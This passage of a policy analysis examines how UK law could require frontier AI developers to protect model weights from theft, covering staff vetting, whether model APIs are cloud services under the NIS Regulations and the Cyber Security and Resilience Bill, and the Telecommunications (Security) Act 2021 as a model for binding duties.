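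Public records can't show which developers hold clearances, because the fact that a site has one is itself OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. Publicity would help a hostile intelligence service find cleared sites. A cleared company may tell government staff and other cleared suppliers about its clearance, but may not disclose it publicly, including in job advertisements. Silence from OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore not indicate whether they have cleared offices in London.

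Indirect clues are weak too. The Companies House register could show that most of a company's directors are foreign, but the company might meet the nationality rule through its UK management board. A job advertisement that asks for vetting may concern work in a government building. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has required eligibility for SC for a research post on AI for intelligence analysis. That requirement doesn't prove that the Institute has a cleared site.

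### Vetting laboratory staff more widely

The people who could do the most damage to a developer may never see government secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that leading American laboratories would need security clearances and much stricter vetting. The case for similar measures in the UK is that an employer can check a candidate's references and criminal record but not MI5's files, which might contain the only warning that a foreign intelligence service had recruited her.

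Current policy may already allow staff at frontier AI developers to be vetted without a new Act. Security Check (SC) clearance is meant for people with regular access to SECRET material, but *National security vetting* extends it to those who could "directly or indirectly bring about the same degree of damage". A researcher who can copy a frontier model's weights arguably fits that description. The Cabinet Office also contemplated vetting in the national infrastructure and in industries regulated for security. However, a government department would have to decide that the post needed vetting, and it is not obvious which department would do so for a frontier developer. The developer would also have to agree to keep people who failed away from the weights, since the vetting rules do not require it to.

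Vetting everyone in a laboratory would seriously damage hiring. UKSV doesn't promise how long vetting will take, and candidates who could work in San Francisco next month might not wait. Some of the best researchers have spent too little time in the UK to complete the process. The developer could move these researchers' jobs overseas, where they might have the same access to the weights without British vetting. Laboratories would also compete with the intelligence agencies for people who can pass. A 2026 post at the Alan Turing Institute that required eligibility for DV offered at most £51,465, a small fraction of what OpenAI spends on each of its British staff.

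Vetting is also intrusive, particularly at DV level. An interview usually lasts about three hours and can cover debts, drug use, family relationships and general political views. The Cabinet Office's 2017 guidance also listed the applicant's sex life. Officials may check records on partners, parents and people who live with the applicant. This intrusion is easier to justify for someone who will read TOP SECRET reports than for a researcher who designs benchmarks and cannot access the model weights.

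Fairness is another problem. A candidate without a job offer cannot appeal against a refusal, and the government may withhold its reasons. A refusal for government work denies her access to the government's secrets, but if every frontier developer in London required the same clearance, a refusal could shut her out of much of her profession in Britain.

A narrower scheme would be easier to defend if it covered only people who can copy the weights out of the developer's systems or let others do so. A lighter check could cover some of the rest. Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, already screens research workers on its contracts who don't hold a suitable clearance. The narrow scheme would not stop an outside hacker, and it would miss an employee whom a foreign intelligence service recruits after she passes, unless managers keep watching for changes.

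A developer can also reduce the number of people who need vetting by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to download its weights. This takes engineering work but, unlike vetting, requires no sponsor or questions about anyone's private life. It also protects the weights from careless employees who would pass vetting.

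## The NIS Regulations 2018 and whether a model API is a cloud service

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations) apply to a company whether or not it accepts them, unlike vetting rules and classified contracts. They don't mention AI, but they cover cloud computing services, and a model API looks a lot like one. If it counts as one, its provider may already have a legal duty to secure the systems that hold the model's weights.

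### Who the Regulations bind

The government made the Regulations to implement an EU directive, and they took effect on 10 May 2018. They put duties on operators of essential services and on relevant digital service providers.

Operators of essential services work in drinking water, health, energy, transport and digital infrastructure (such as the systems that look up web addresses). Under the *Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, a company becomes an operator automatically if it provides a listed service that relies on computer networks and passes the threshold for that kind of service. A sector's regulator can also designate a company below the threshold if an incident there would probably cause significant disruption, and must consider national security when deciding. But the company must still provide a listed kind of service, and training or selling AI models isn't one,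 so no regulator could designate a frontier developer for that work, however much damage a theft might do.

A relevant digital service provider runs an online marketplace, an online search engine or a cloud computing service for customers in the UK. Small firms are exempt. The Information Commissioner's Office guidance *Digital service providers* defines a small firm as one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet below €10 million. A provider in a group has to count the whole group, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are far too big for the exemption.

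On the ICO's wording, a new laboratory with 40 researchers, €5 million of API sales and €1 billion from investors would probably be exempt because its turnover is under the limit, even if a foreign intelligence service badly wanted its model. The limits come from a European Commission recommendation written with ordinary small businesses in mind, few of which own anything a state would try to steal.

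The government describes the test slightly differently. In a passage on managed service providers, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) say that a company comes into scope only if it both has at least 50 staff and exceeds €10 million. A laboratory with 40 staff and €100 million of sales would be exempt on that account but not on the ICO's. A developer near the threshold can settle which account is right by reading the recommendation itself.

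### Foreign providers and their representatives

A provider with its head office abroad must nominate a UK representative within three months of first offering its service in the UK, and give the ICO the representative's contact details. The representative can be any person or company established in the UK and able to act for the provider. An American developer could nominate its London subsidiary. The subsidiary would then receive the ICO's letters, but the American company would remain the provider.

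A foreign company meets the definition of a relevant digital service provider only once it has nominated a representative, and the Information Commissioner can serve enforcement notices only on relevant digital service providers. A company that never nominates a representative can therefore argue that it is not subject to enforcement. A court might well reject this argument, because failure to nominate is on the list of breaches the Commissioner can act on, and including it would serve little purpose if the argument were right. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would remove the problem by covering providers "whether or not" they are established in the UK.

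Providers must also register with the ICO, which charges no fee, but failure to register is not listed among the breaches that can lead to an enforcement notice or a fine. The law firm Fieldfisher notes that the register isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether a frontier developer has registered, or for which of its services.

### The security duty

A relevant digital service provider must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the systems it uses to provide its service in the UK. The Regulations define security as the ability to resist anything that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data on those systems. Weights loaded on an API server are data on such a system, and a spy who copies them compromises their confidentiality. The NIS duty therefore fits theft of weights much better than the essential services limb of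 the CNI definition.

The provider must also prevent and minimise the effects of incidents "with a view to ensuring the continuity" of its service, and a theft that leaves the API running doesn't threaten continuity. A provider's lawyer would rely on those words, though they qualify only this part of the duty. Clause 8 of the Bill would delete them. *Relevant digital service providers* (2025), a UK government factsheet, explains that the change is meant to make clear that confidentiality matters as well as continuity, and that the duty extends to other companies' systems on which the service depends.

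This would protect the copies of a frontier model that answer British customers' requests. It would probably protect those copies even on foreign servers, because the wording requires only the service, not the machines, to be in the UK. It would not protect an unreleased model on a separate research cluster, since no British customer's service relies on it.

The duty could still affect staff in London. If a researcher at King's Cross has an account that can read the deployed copy of the model, that account is a risk to the provider's systems. The provider has to manage that risk even if a different company in the group employs the researcher. It might remove the account's read access or require a second person to approve downloads.

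The Regulations require a provider to have regard to the state of the art and reach a level of security appropriate to the risk, but they give no checklist for doing so. At present the provider must also take into account the security of its facilities, incident handling, business continuity, monitoring and testing, and international standards. Ministers plan to replace those headings with new requirements in secondary legislation. A developer could hardly claim that it couldn't foresee a hostile state trying to steal its model weights, because the government publicly listed weight theft as a threat in January. But nobody has said how much a company must spend to resist such an attempt. The Information Commissioner, whose office deals mainly with personal data, would have to judge. The Commissioner must consult GCHQ where necessary, which would help.

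### Inspections and fines

The Commissioner can demand information, enter a provider's premises, interview staff, run tests and require documents "wherever" the provider holds them, but the power of entry covers only the premises of a regulated company. If the company that sells a model has no office at King's Cross, an inspector might not be able to enter the building there where the researchers work.

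The Commissioner's power to demand information has a similar weakness, because it applies only to companies that are already relevant digital service providers. A company that denies being one can therefore dispute an information notice as well. A sector regulator, by contrast, can send a notice to anyone to find out whether they are an operator of essential services.

Fines have three ceilings:

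- £1 million for a breach that is not "material", such as failing to nominate a representative
- £8.5 million for a material breach, such as failing in the security duty
- £17 million for a material breach that created, or could have created, a significant risk to the service or a significant impact on it

If an intruder stole a company's model weights without disrupting its service, the company could argue that its penalty should be capped at £8.5 million because the service was never in danger. That is less than four times OpenAI's average cost per British employee in 2025. The Bill has its own clause on penalties, so the caps may change.

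An enforcement notice may matter more to a company of this size than a fine. It can require the company to take specific steps by a set date, and if the company does not comply, the Commissioner can ask a court for an injunction after 28 days. A provider can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, including on the ground that the decision was wrong in law, and could use that ground to argue that a model API is not a cloud service.

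### The 2018 definition

Under the 2018 text, a digital service is a cloud computing service if it enables access to a pool of computing resources that is "scalable and elastic" and can be shared. The ICO explains most of these terms using the original EU directive.

The Regulations take their definition of a **digital service** from another EU directive, which covers services normally provided for payment, at a distance, electronically and at the customer's request. A model API meets all four conditions. The ICO adds that the customers must be external, so a model that only the developer's own staff can use does not qualify.

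A provider can **enable access** to computing resources without owning the computers. In the ICO's view, a broker that gives customers access to other companies' clouds may itself count as a provider. A developer therefore isn't exempt just because it rents its servers from a cloud company. Likewise, a start-up that resells several developers' models through one interface may not be exempt just because it doesn't hold the weights.

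The directive's list of "computing resources" includes "applications and services" as well as servers and storage, and a hosted model is an application, a service or both. A customer of a model API can't install programs on the server or choose which machine to use, and gets back only the model's output. Those limits would be a good reason to exclude model APIs if "computing resources" meant only raw machines.

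Resources are scalable if the provider allocates them flexibly, wherever they are, to handle changes in demand. They are elastic if the provider can add and release them quickly as the workload changes. A shop might send a model a thousand questions an hour on an ordinary night and a million on the day of a sale. The API provider brings more chips into use, and the shop pays for the extra requests without buying hardware. Most providers limit how fast a customer can send requests, but cloud companies also set quotas and are still regarded as cloud companies.

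**Shareable** means that many users share access to the service on the same equipment, while the provider processes each user's work separately. API servers commonly run several customers' requests in one batch, but each answer depends only on its own request, which seems close enough to separate processing. A bank that pays for dedicated servers is a harder case because it doesn't share the equipment.

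Taken one element at a time, then, an ordinary model API fits the definition fairly comfortably.

### Why a lawyer might still say no

The definition also fits almost everything else online. The same reasoning would make an online accounts package or a dating app a cloud service, since both run on servers that expand with demand. Gibbons and Coutts (2026) object in *UK Cybersecurity Reform* that nearly every modern digital service is "software as a service", meaning that the customer uses a finished program over the internet, and warn that a loose definition could capture all applications. They want "cloud" to mean infrastructure and platforms. Gibbons is an in-house lawyer at Meta, which would benefit from a narrow reading, but the argument is reasonable.

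The structure of the Regulations gives it some support, because the separate entries for marketplaces and search engines would have been largely redundant if every online application were a cloud service.

The ICO takes a middle position on which services count as cloud computing. It regards companies that rent out computing infrastructure or platforms for building software as cloud providers. Software as a service counts "only to the extent" that it gives the customer a scalable and elastic pool of resources. An accounts package arguably doesn't, because the customer is buying bookkeeping and the supplier manages the computing resources behind it.

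A model API could well be a cloud service even if Gibbons and Coutts are right about ordinary applications. Developers usually charge by the amount of text the model processes, which is close to charging for computation. The customer is typically a programmer who builds her own product on the API, as she would on a cloud platform. Some developers also let customers adapt a model with their own data or run code on the developer's servers, which makes the API even more like a cloud platform.

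The law firm Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* says the scope of the current definition "has given rise to some uncertainty". According to Fieldfisher, people generally accept that the Regulations cover infrastructure and platforms, but software providers have tended to weigh the risks when deciding whether to register. One reason they hold back is that registering can bring them to the regulator's attention.

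### The definition in the Bill

The Bill would replace the 2018 definition. In UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the version introduced in November 2025, clause 7 keeps the scalable, elastic and shareable pool and gives "networks, servers, software and storage" as examples of computing resources. It then adds these conditions:

- Users must have broad remote access, from any authorised location and on any capable device.
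- The service must be "capable of being provided on demand and on a self-service basis".
- The pool may be spread over two or more locations.
- The provider must not be running the service solely for its own business.
- The service must not be a managed service, a separate category under the Bill for companies that look after customers' IT systems.

An ordinary model API meets this test. A programmer with an access key can use it from any laptop, and can usually sign up with a payment card and start within minutes. The reference to software makes it harder to argue that only hardware counts.

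The self-service condition could exclude the most dangerous models. A developer that thinks a model is too good at hacking may offer it only to organisations it has approved one by one, and could then argue that the service isn't available on demand. The counterargument is that approved customers can serve themselves from then on, and that the Bill requires only that the service be "capable" of self-service. The wording leaves room for the developer's argument, even though it would be perverse if restricting a model because of its risks also removed the duty to protect it.

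A committee of MPs amended clause 7 on 5 February 2026, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A government amendment defined "scalable", "elastic" and "shareable" separately. The definitions closely follow the old directive's wording, so they make little difference to a model API, except that the requirement for shared equipment would now be in the law itself. The Lords considered the Bill after this, so the clause's final text needs checking.

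In the same debate, Alison Griffiths, a Conservative MP, worried that AI was changing cloud services so quickly that the definition would soon be out of date. Narayan's reply for the government, the nearest thing to a ministerial view, was that by describing broad characteristics "we capture both commercial cloud and AI deployments".

His statement is less decisive than it sounds because he didn't explain what an AI deployment was. He may have meant models that customers reach through an API, but he could equally have meant companies that rent out AI chips, which are cloud providers on any reading. Courts sometimes consider what a minister told Parliament about an ambiguous provision, but they expect the statement itself to be clear. Narayan also told the committee that the policy behind the definition had not changed, which makes it difficult to argue that the Bill deliberately extends to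 a new kind of service.

His remark is also consistent with the written answer the Lords received that month, in which a minister said the Bill does not specifically bring AI companies into scope. An AI developer can still fall within the Bill as a cloud provider.

Other official evidence is weaker. The explanatory notes' few lines on the cloud definition don't mention AI. Ben Spencer, the shadow minister, included "access to large language models" in the supply of cloud computing, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). But he was talking about government procurement, and he also included data centres, which the Bill treats as a separate category. Later, in a list of Lords amendments published by UK Parliament, Lord Birt proposed adding software and platform providers to the definition of a relevant digital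 service provider, presumably because he thought the Bill didn't clearly cover them.

### Which company has the duty

Even if a model API is a cloud service, the duty falls on the company that provides it, which may not be the company that built the model. The contract with the British customer, rather than the branding on the website, shows which company is the provider.

**A model sold through a parent's cloud platform.** If a British insurer uses Gemini through Google's cloud business, the provider is whichever Google company contracts with the insurer. That company is almost certainly a cloud provider already because it rents out storage and servers, so whether a model API is itself a cloud service matters less here. Its duty covers the systems behind its cloud service, presumably including those that run Gemini. DeepMind Technologies, which had no outside customers in 2024, would have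 no duty of its own.

The position is similar when a developer sells through an unrelated company's cloud. The cloud company must protect the copy of the weights on its servers. The developer has no duty for that sale under the 2018 rules, although the Bill would let a regulator designate the developer as a critical supplier in some circumstances. The Bill would also make clear that the cloud company must consider risks from the developer's systems if its own service depends on them, for example because the developer supplies new versions of the model.

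Whether a developer's own API counts as a cloud service matters because the developer may have no other cloud business. If it does count, the company that contracts with customers must secure it, and if that company is American, it needs a British representative. OpenAI's British company sells its services to its parent, so it is unlikely to be the provider. Its London staff would be relevant only through their access to the provider's systems.

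**A consumer chatbot.** A person who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday is using a finished application, the kind of product Gibbons and Coutts would exclude. She probably pays a flat monthly fee or nothing, and isn't aware of drawing on a pool of computing resources. The Bill's new conditions don't exclude the chatbot, since she can use it on demand from any phone. Still, the case for calling it a cloud service is weaker than for an API, and a court that wanted to limit the definition might well include the API and exclude the chatbot.

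The distinction between an API and a chatbot may not matter much in practice for the security of the model weights. If the API is covered and the same servers also run the chatbot, the provider has to secure those servers for its API customers.

A laboratory that only trains models has no external customers, so it provides no digital service. The same would apply to a start-up that had spent two years on a model it had not yet released, even if the model's weights were among the most valuable in the world. The security duty would begin, if at all, when the start-up opened an API.

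The laboratory may get some indirect protection in the meantime. If it trains on rented servers, the cloud company that owns them has a duty to secure its service, including the data customers store there. That duty helps against an intruder who breaks into the cloud company, but much less against one who logs in with a researcher's stolen password.

A research company inside a large group is harder to classify if it gives sister companies access to computing resources, because each sister is a separate legal person. The ICO excludes services that a company maintains only "internally", and the Bill excludes those a provider runs solely for its own business. Neither exclusion clearly covers services provided to a sister company. Gibbons and Coutts ask for wording that expressly excludes services within a group, arguing that it is enough to regulate the service sold to the public.

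### Chatbots that search the web

The Regulations could also cover a developer that provides an online search engine, which is a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites on any subject and "returns links" to relevant information. A chatbot that answers from what it learned in training does not qualify because it returns no links.

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer and cite the pages they used. A user can ask about anything, and the reply contains links to related information. Read literally, this may meet the definition, which does not require links to be the main part of the reply. The opposing argument is that the user asked for an answer and the links are only references, as in an encyclopedia. The chatbot may also decide not to search.

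Whether a chatbot counts as a search engine could depend on who runs the underlying search. The ICO does not treat a website as a search engine merely because it embeds someone else's search. The law firm Stevens & Bolton agrees, and adds that the regulations may cover the company behind the embedded search. A chatbot looks rather like the embedding website if it sends its queries to another company's search engine, but much more like a search engine if its developer has built its own index of the web.

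The regulations may apply to Google more simply, through its search engine. The ICO names Google as an example of a web search operator, and Google uses Gemini models to write answers that appear above some of its search results. The systems that run those models are arguably part of what Google relies on to provide its search engine. If so, Google already has a duty to protect the model weights on them, whether or not a model API is a cloud service. The duty would cover only the versions of Gemini that Google uses in search, which may not be its most capable.

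### Getting an answer

Whether a model API is a cloud service appears to be undecided. The ICO's guidance does not mention any AI product, and it evidently predates the public chatbots, since it promises an update for 2021. A company that needs certainty should ask the ICO directly, because anything the regulator may have told another provider privately would not appear in published documents.

On the wording alone, a general-purpose model API sold to outside customers is probably a cloud computing service under both the 2018 definition and the Bill's. The ICO could say so by adding a paragraph to its guidance. The tribunal could decide the point only if the ICO first took action against a provider and the provider appealed.

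Ministers could cover AI model services more firmly by naming them as a category of digital service instead of relying on the word "cloud". According to the government's factsheet, secondary legislation may add further categories. Ministers could also specify that the duty covers models a company has trained but not released, which no definition based on customers will do. The 2018 definition remains the law until ministers bring the new one into force.

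## The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 as a model for binding duties

The NIS Regulations may already require the provider of a model API to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, but they leave the provider to work out what those are. Telecoms companies had much the same freedom until Parliament passed the *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021*. They must now also follow detailed regulations, with a code of practice that sets deadlines and a regulator that can inspect the companies.

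The Act does not apply to frontier AI developers. It covers companies that run networks or carry signals for the public, and a developer's customers reach its model over someone else's network. But the Act is the most complete British example of how the state could make a developer protect its model weights.

### Why operators no longer set their own standard

Before 2021, the Communications Act 2003 required operators to manage security risks to their networks, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, could enforce that duty. But the law didn't specify which controls an operator needed, so each company largely decided for itself.

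The government reviewed the supply chain for British telecoms networks in 2018 and 2019. According to UK Parliament's *Telecommunications (Security) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2021), the review attributed the industry's inadequate security to a lack of incentives to manage risk. Customers can compare mobile networks on price and coverage, but they can't see whether a network's engineers share an administrator's password. An operator that spends heavily on security therefore raises its costs without winning customers. Frontier AI developers have their own incentive to prevent theft of their model weights, but their customers can't compare security either.

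The problem became urgent because of Huawei, a Chinese company that supplied much of the equipment in British mobile and broadband networks. The government considered it a high-risk vendor because Chinese law could oblige it to help Chinese intelligence. In January 2020 ministers decided to keep Huawei out of the most sensitive parts of the networks and cap its share of the rest at 35%. Then the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and the NCSC concluded that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July ministers announced that operators must stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027, but the government still needed a statute to enforce this.

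### From a general duty to a list of controls

The Act inserts new sections into the Communications Act. Section 105A requires a provider to identify and reduce the risks of a security compromise and prepare for one. If a compromise happens, section 105C requires the provider to prevent adverse effects "on the network or service or otherwise". The words "or otherwise" extend the duty to harm that does not affect the provider's own customers.

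Ministers can then specify measures in regulations if they consider each one appropriate and proportionate. A provider that follows the regulations still has the general duty, as *Security of public electronic communications networks and services* makes clear. The regulations could apply to a single provider, according to *Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2021). That would suit an industry with only a handful of frontier developers.

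The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 took effect in October 2022. Operators must limit who can access the most sensitive functions of a network, keep logs of that access for 13 months and test their defences as an attacker would. They must also be able to run the network without relying on people or equipment abroad, if necessary. The regulations bar some monitoring tools from being located in, or accessible from, four countries, including China and Russia.

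A code of practice, published in December 2022, gives the technical detail. It divides providers by turnover into Tier 1 (£1 billion or more), Tier 2 (£50 million up to £1 billion) and Tier 3 (below £50 million). The target dates for Tier 1 companies ran from March 2024 for the simplest measures to March 2028 for the hardest. Tier 2 companies had longer for some of the early measures. The timetable is not aimed at Tier 3 companies, but they still have the statutory duties. The government consulted on changes to the code in 2025, so these dates need checking against the current edition.

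A company does not break the law merely by departing from the code, but Ofcom can demand an explanation and must take the code into account when deciding whether the company has met its duties. A company can therefore use a better control than the one in the code if it can defend the choice.

Under the 2021 Act, Ofcom can assess a provider's compliance itself or arrange for someone else to do it. It can also require tests, interview staff and enter premises. The maximum penalty for breaching the security duties is 10% of turnover, or £100,000 a day while a breach continues (both figures need to be confirmed in the current text). The maximum fine under the NIS Regulations is £17 million.

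Private claims are possible too. The law firm Wiggin's *Telecommunications (Security) Bill receives Royal Assent* explains that providers owe the duties to everyone a breach may affect. *Unpacking the Telecommunications Act 2021*, a summary by the software supplier Cerillion, adds that any affected individual can sue, but a claimant first needs Ofcom's consent.

### What counts as a security compromise

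The Act's definition of a "security compromise" includes anything that affects the availability, performance or functionality of a network or service. It also includes unauthorised access, "or anything that enables such access", and loss of confidentiality. The loss of confidentiality can involve the signals a network carries or any data stored electronically, so long as the compromise occurs in connection with the network or service.

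An intruder who copies an operator's customer records causes a security compromise under the Act, even if no call is interrupted. Nobody has to show that the theft threatened continuity, which a model provider might dispute under the 2018 NIS Regulations. Because the definition includes the words "anything that enables", stealing an administrator's password is also a compromise, even before the intruder uses it.

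The definition could already protect a copy of a developer's weights. If a mobile operator licensed a model and ran it inside its own network to deal with faults, the weights would be data stored electronically. Stealing them through the network would arguably be a security compromise, and the operator, not the developer, would have the duty to prevent it.

### Huawei and designated vendor directions

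Another part of the Act lets ministers deal with a risky supplier through its customers. A minister first issues a notice designating the vendor, then a "designated vendor direction" that sets out how telecoms providers may use the vendor's goods or services. The direction must be necessary for national security and proportionate. It can ban purchases or require providers to remove existing equipment, and the minister can forbid a provider to discuss the direction.

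In October 2022 the government designated Huawei and sent 35 providers directions that gave the 2020 timetable legal force. It gave operators until the end of 2023 to remove Huawei from the core of their networks, eleven months longer than it had first proposed. BT still missed that deadline, although it said it had moved about 99% of its core traffic to other equipment.

Oliver Dowden, then the digital secretary, told MPs in July 2020 that the ban and the January restrictions would together delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. BT had estimated that the January restrictions alone would cost it £500 million. These figures mostly reflect the replacement of equipment, so they are a poor guide to the cost of the Act's ordinary controls. An AI developer that removed download rights from most of its researchers wouldn't have to replace network equipment, though its experiments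 might go more slowly.

There is less evidence about compliance. Ofcom reports on it to the Secretary of State, who decides whether to publish. Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million in July 2024 after a fault stopped thousands of 999 calls from connecting. The fine was for an outage rather than a theft of data, and readers would need to check Ofcom's decision to see how far it depended on the new duties. A public record of telecoms companies resisting spies under the Act would be more useful here, but both the companies and the spies have reasons to keep that secret.

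### A version for frontier developers

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, has proposed a new clause that resembles part of this regime. The clause, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would let AISI set safety standards for certain frontier AI systems, inspect the systems and their developers' practices, order improvements, and suspend systems that fail to conform.

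But his clause is mainly about what a model can do. AISI could use the powers only where a model's capabilities posed a material risk to the systems behind essential activities, and the clause does not mention theft of weights. A telecoms-style regime for weights might instead look like this:

| Layer | Telecoms | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers of public networks and services | Companies that can copy the weights of a model above a set threshold |
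| What counts as a compromise | Interruption, unauthorised access, loss of confidentiality and more | Unauthorised access to weights, copying or tampering, and anything that enables them |
| Code of practice | Tiers by turnover, deadlines up to 2028 | Tiers by the model's capabilities, deadlines tied to training |
| Inspector | Ofcom, with help from the NCSC | Ofcom or a new unit, with help from the NCSC and AISI |
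| Maximum penalty | 10% of turnover | 10% of the group's turnover, or a large fixed sum if higher |

Whether a developer has the duty should not depend on its customers. Otherwise, a start-up could leave a very valuable unreleased model unprotected, as it can under the NIS Regulations. Ministers could set the threshold by the amount of computing power used in training or by the model's capabilities, the two main criteria in Lord Clement-Jones's clause. Computing power is easier to measure, but a threshold based on it goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it.

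A duty on "the developer" of Gemini would start an argument over whether that means DeepMind Technologies, Google LLC or Alphabet. A duty on every company whose staff or systems can copy the model's weights would avoid most of that argument, and would also cover a cloud company that stores a copy for somebody else.

The telecoms definition of a compromise needs to be adjusted to exclude a developer's deliberate publication of its own weights, which is not a compromise. Parliament would also have to decide how to treat a rival that sends a model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival never obtains the weights but may obtain much of their value. This probably belongs in a separate rule, because the best defences against it are limits on customers' accounts rather than server security.

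The code could then require particular controls for the weights themselves. Officials could borrow from the government's voluntary AI security guidance, and the telecoms regulations suggest several of these:

- a register of every copy of the weights, including copies on other companies' servers
- accounts that let researchers run a model without downloading it, with a second person's approval for any export
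- a cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights
- access logs that the developer keeps for at least 13 months
- regular tests in which outside specialists try to steal the weights

If the cap limited the machines to sending out one megabit per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about six months. By then the developer might have noticed the intruder or replaced the model. But a busy API may need more capacity than that for its answers, so the code would need to let them out by a separate route that can't carry the weights.

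Turnover is a bad way to sort AI developers into tiers. A mobile company with more revenue usually serves more people, so its failure does more harm, but a small laboratory's model can be as attractive to thieves as a large one's. The telecoms timetable is also too slow for AI, because it gave the largest operators more than five years to implement the hardest measures, and a frontier developer could train and retire several generations of models in that time. A better rule would require the main protections before a developer trains a model that is likely to cross the threshold.

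Choosing an inspector is harder. Ofcom has run a regime of this kind since 2022, but AI laboratories are very different from the companies it usually regulates. AISI understands the models, but it depends on developers' goodwill for access and might lose some of that goodwill if it could also fine them. The NCSC has the same problem, because a company is more likely to describe its weaknesses to an adviser than to an enforcer. Under the telecoms regime, Ofcom enforces the law while the NCSC provides technical advice, and the same division of roles could work for AI.

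The maximum fine depends on whose turnover Parliament chooses to count. OpenAI's reported worldwide revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, so a 10% fine would be $1.3 billion. If only OpenAI UK Ltd's income of £293 million counted, the limit would be about £29 million. A percentage-based fine would be zero for a start-up with no sales, so the law would also need a fixed sum.

### When the developer can leave

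The parallel between telecoms operators and frontier AI developers is weakest on location. A mobile network needs masts near its British customers, so its operator can't escape British law by moving abroad. A frontier developer can train its next model and keep the weights overseas while still serving customers in Britain. If the duty applied only to weights on British soil, the cheapest way to comply would be to move them abroad.

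Parliament could instead make the duty a condition of selling in the UK. Any developer that offered a frontier model to British customers would have to protect the model's weights wherever they were stored, just as a foreign carmaker has to meet British safety standards before selling cars here. Ofcom couldn't inspect a data centre in Nevada without permission, but the law could require the developer to pay for an independent audit and hand over the results.

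The European Union's AI Act already imposes a similar duty. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cyber security. The duty applies to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, including American companies. A British duty with compatible terms would add little to the cost of complying with the European one, so developers would be less likely to leave Britain over it.

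Market access gives Britain only limited leverage, though, because Britain is a much smaller market than the EU or the United States. If British customers brought in 3% of a developer's revenue, it might rather lose them than slow its research worldwide. It could also threaten to withhold only its best model from British cyber defenders, and ministers would find it hard to dismiss that threat. Restricting market access would put no pressure on a laboratory that sells nothing in Britain.

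Parliament could cover some of those laboratories with a second trigger, applying the duty to any company whose staff in the UK can read or copy frontier weights. Google DeepMind would find it harder to move its London researchers than to move files. A developer could still escape the duty by removing London accounts' access to the weights, but the law would then have partly succeeded, because a spy could no longer reach the weights by recruiting or hacking someone in London.

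Market access probably works best as leverage when British rules require what a careful developer already does. It gives Britain little power to make a reluctant developer spend much more unless other governments demand the same.

### The vendor powers in the 2026 Bill

On 24 August 2026 the government tabled 64 amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would extend one part of the telecoms model, the power over risky vendors, to other sectors. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported in late November that the Lords would return to the Bill on 7 December. The final wording may therefore differ from the August text.

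Under that text, a minister can give a company a "vendor-related direction" if its use of another company's goods, services or facilities creates or could create a risk to national security. The direction must be necessary and proportionate. It might require a water company to stop buying from a supplier, restrict its use of the supplier's software or remove equipment. Liz Lloyd, the cyber minister, described the aim as protecting everyday services, according to IT Pro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures*.

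The proposed powers use the same basic method that ministers used against Huawei, but they are broader and easier to use in secret. The Record's *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* points out that ministers would not have to designate the vendor publicly or send it a copy of the direction. They would have to publish a notice naming the company that received the direction, but could leave out the vendor's name. The Record counts this notice as a safeguard that the telecoms law lacks, but the difference is smaller than that suggests because the 2021 Act already requires ministers to lay directions before Parliament unless doing so would harm national security.

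The powers would reach companies regulated under the NIS Regulations and others that ministers name in further regulations. Ministers could name only those that carry on an activity ministers consider essential to the economy or daily life, or that supply something such an activity needs. Both Houses would normally have to approve the further regulations first. In an emergency ministers could make them immediately, but they would lapse after 28 days unless Parliament approved them.

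*Memorandum from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2026) presents directions as a backstop. Companies would first voluntarily refer doubtful purchases to the government for advice. Ministers could later make referral compulsory, and the department doesn't intend to use the direction power until it has set time limits for decisions. The department had not yet decided whether it or the Cabinet Office would give the directions.

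According to Mondaq, Lord Holmes objected that ministers were creating "a parallel high-risk vendor regime" and could force companies to submit technology contracts for clearance before signing them. His objection to compulsory clearance has merit, because a hospital that wanted to change its AI supplier quickly after a security failure might have to wait for officials to approve the new one.

These amendments copy the vendor part of the 2021 Act without giving vendors a general duty to secure themselves. If a minister thought a developer's model was unsafe for hospitals, the minister would direct the hospitals. The developer would lose customers and might improve its security to win them back, but it would not have broken any rule.

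Theft of weights might not even justify such a direction. The minister has to identify a risk from the hospital's use of the model, but the hospital's copy works as it did before the theft. The best argument for a direction is that the thief can experiment on a private copy, without the developer noticing, and find inputs that make the hospital's system misbehave. That is a risk from using the model, and a serious one if the system has access to patients' records.

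A developer could also receive a direction itself. If a grid operator came to depend on its model, ministers might name the developer as a supplier of essential services and order it to stop using a risky supplier of its own, such as a foreign contractor that maintains the servers. The clauses are well suited to the theft of model weights because the national security risk need not concern the electricity supply, and a direction can cover things done outside the UK. After the August amendments, the Bill's separate power to give general national security directions would extend to the same kinds of company.

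The vendor power would still cover only risks from the developer's suppliers, and only in systems that support the essential service or are associated with them. An unreleased model on a separate research cluster would probably not be covered. A minister would also have to learn about the contractor before giving the direction, whereas section 105A requires telecoms companies to look for such risks themselves.

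## Security advice to AI companies from the NPSA and NCSC

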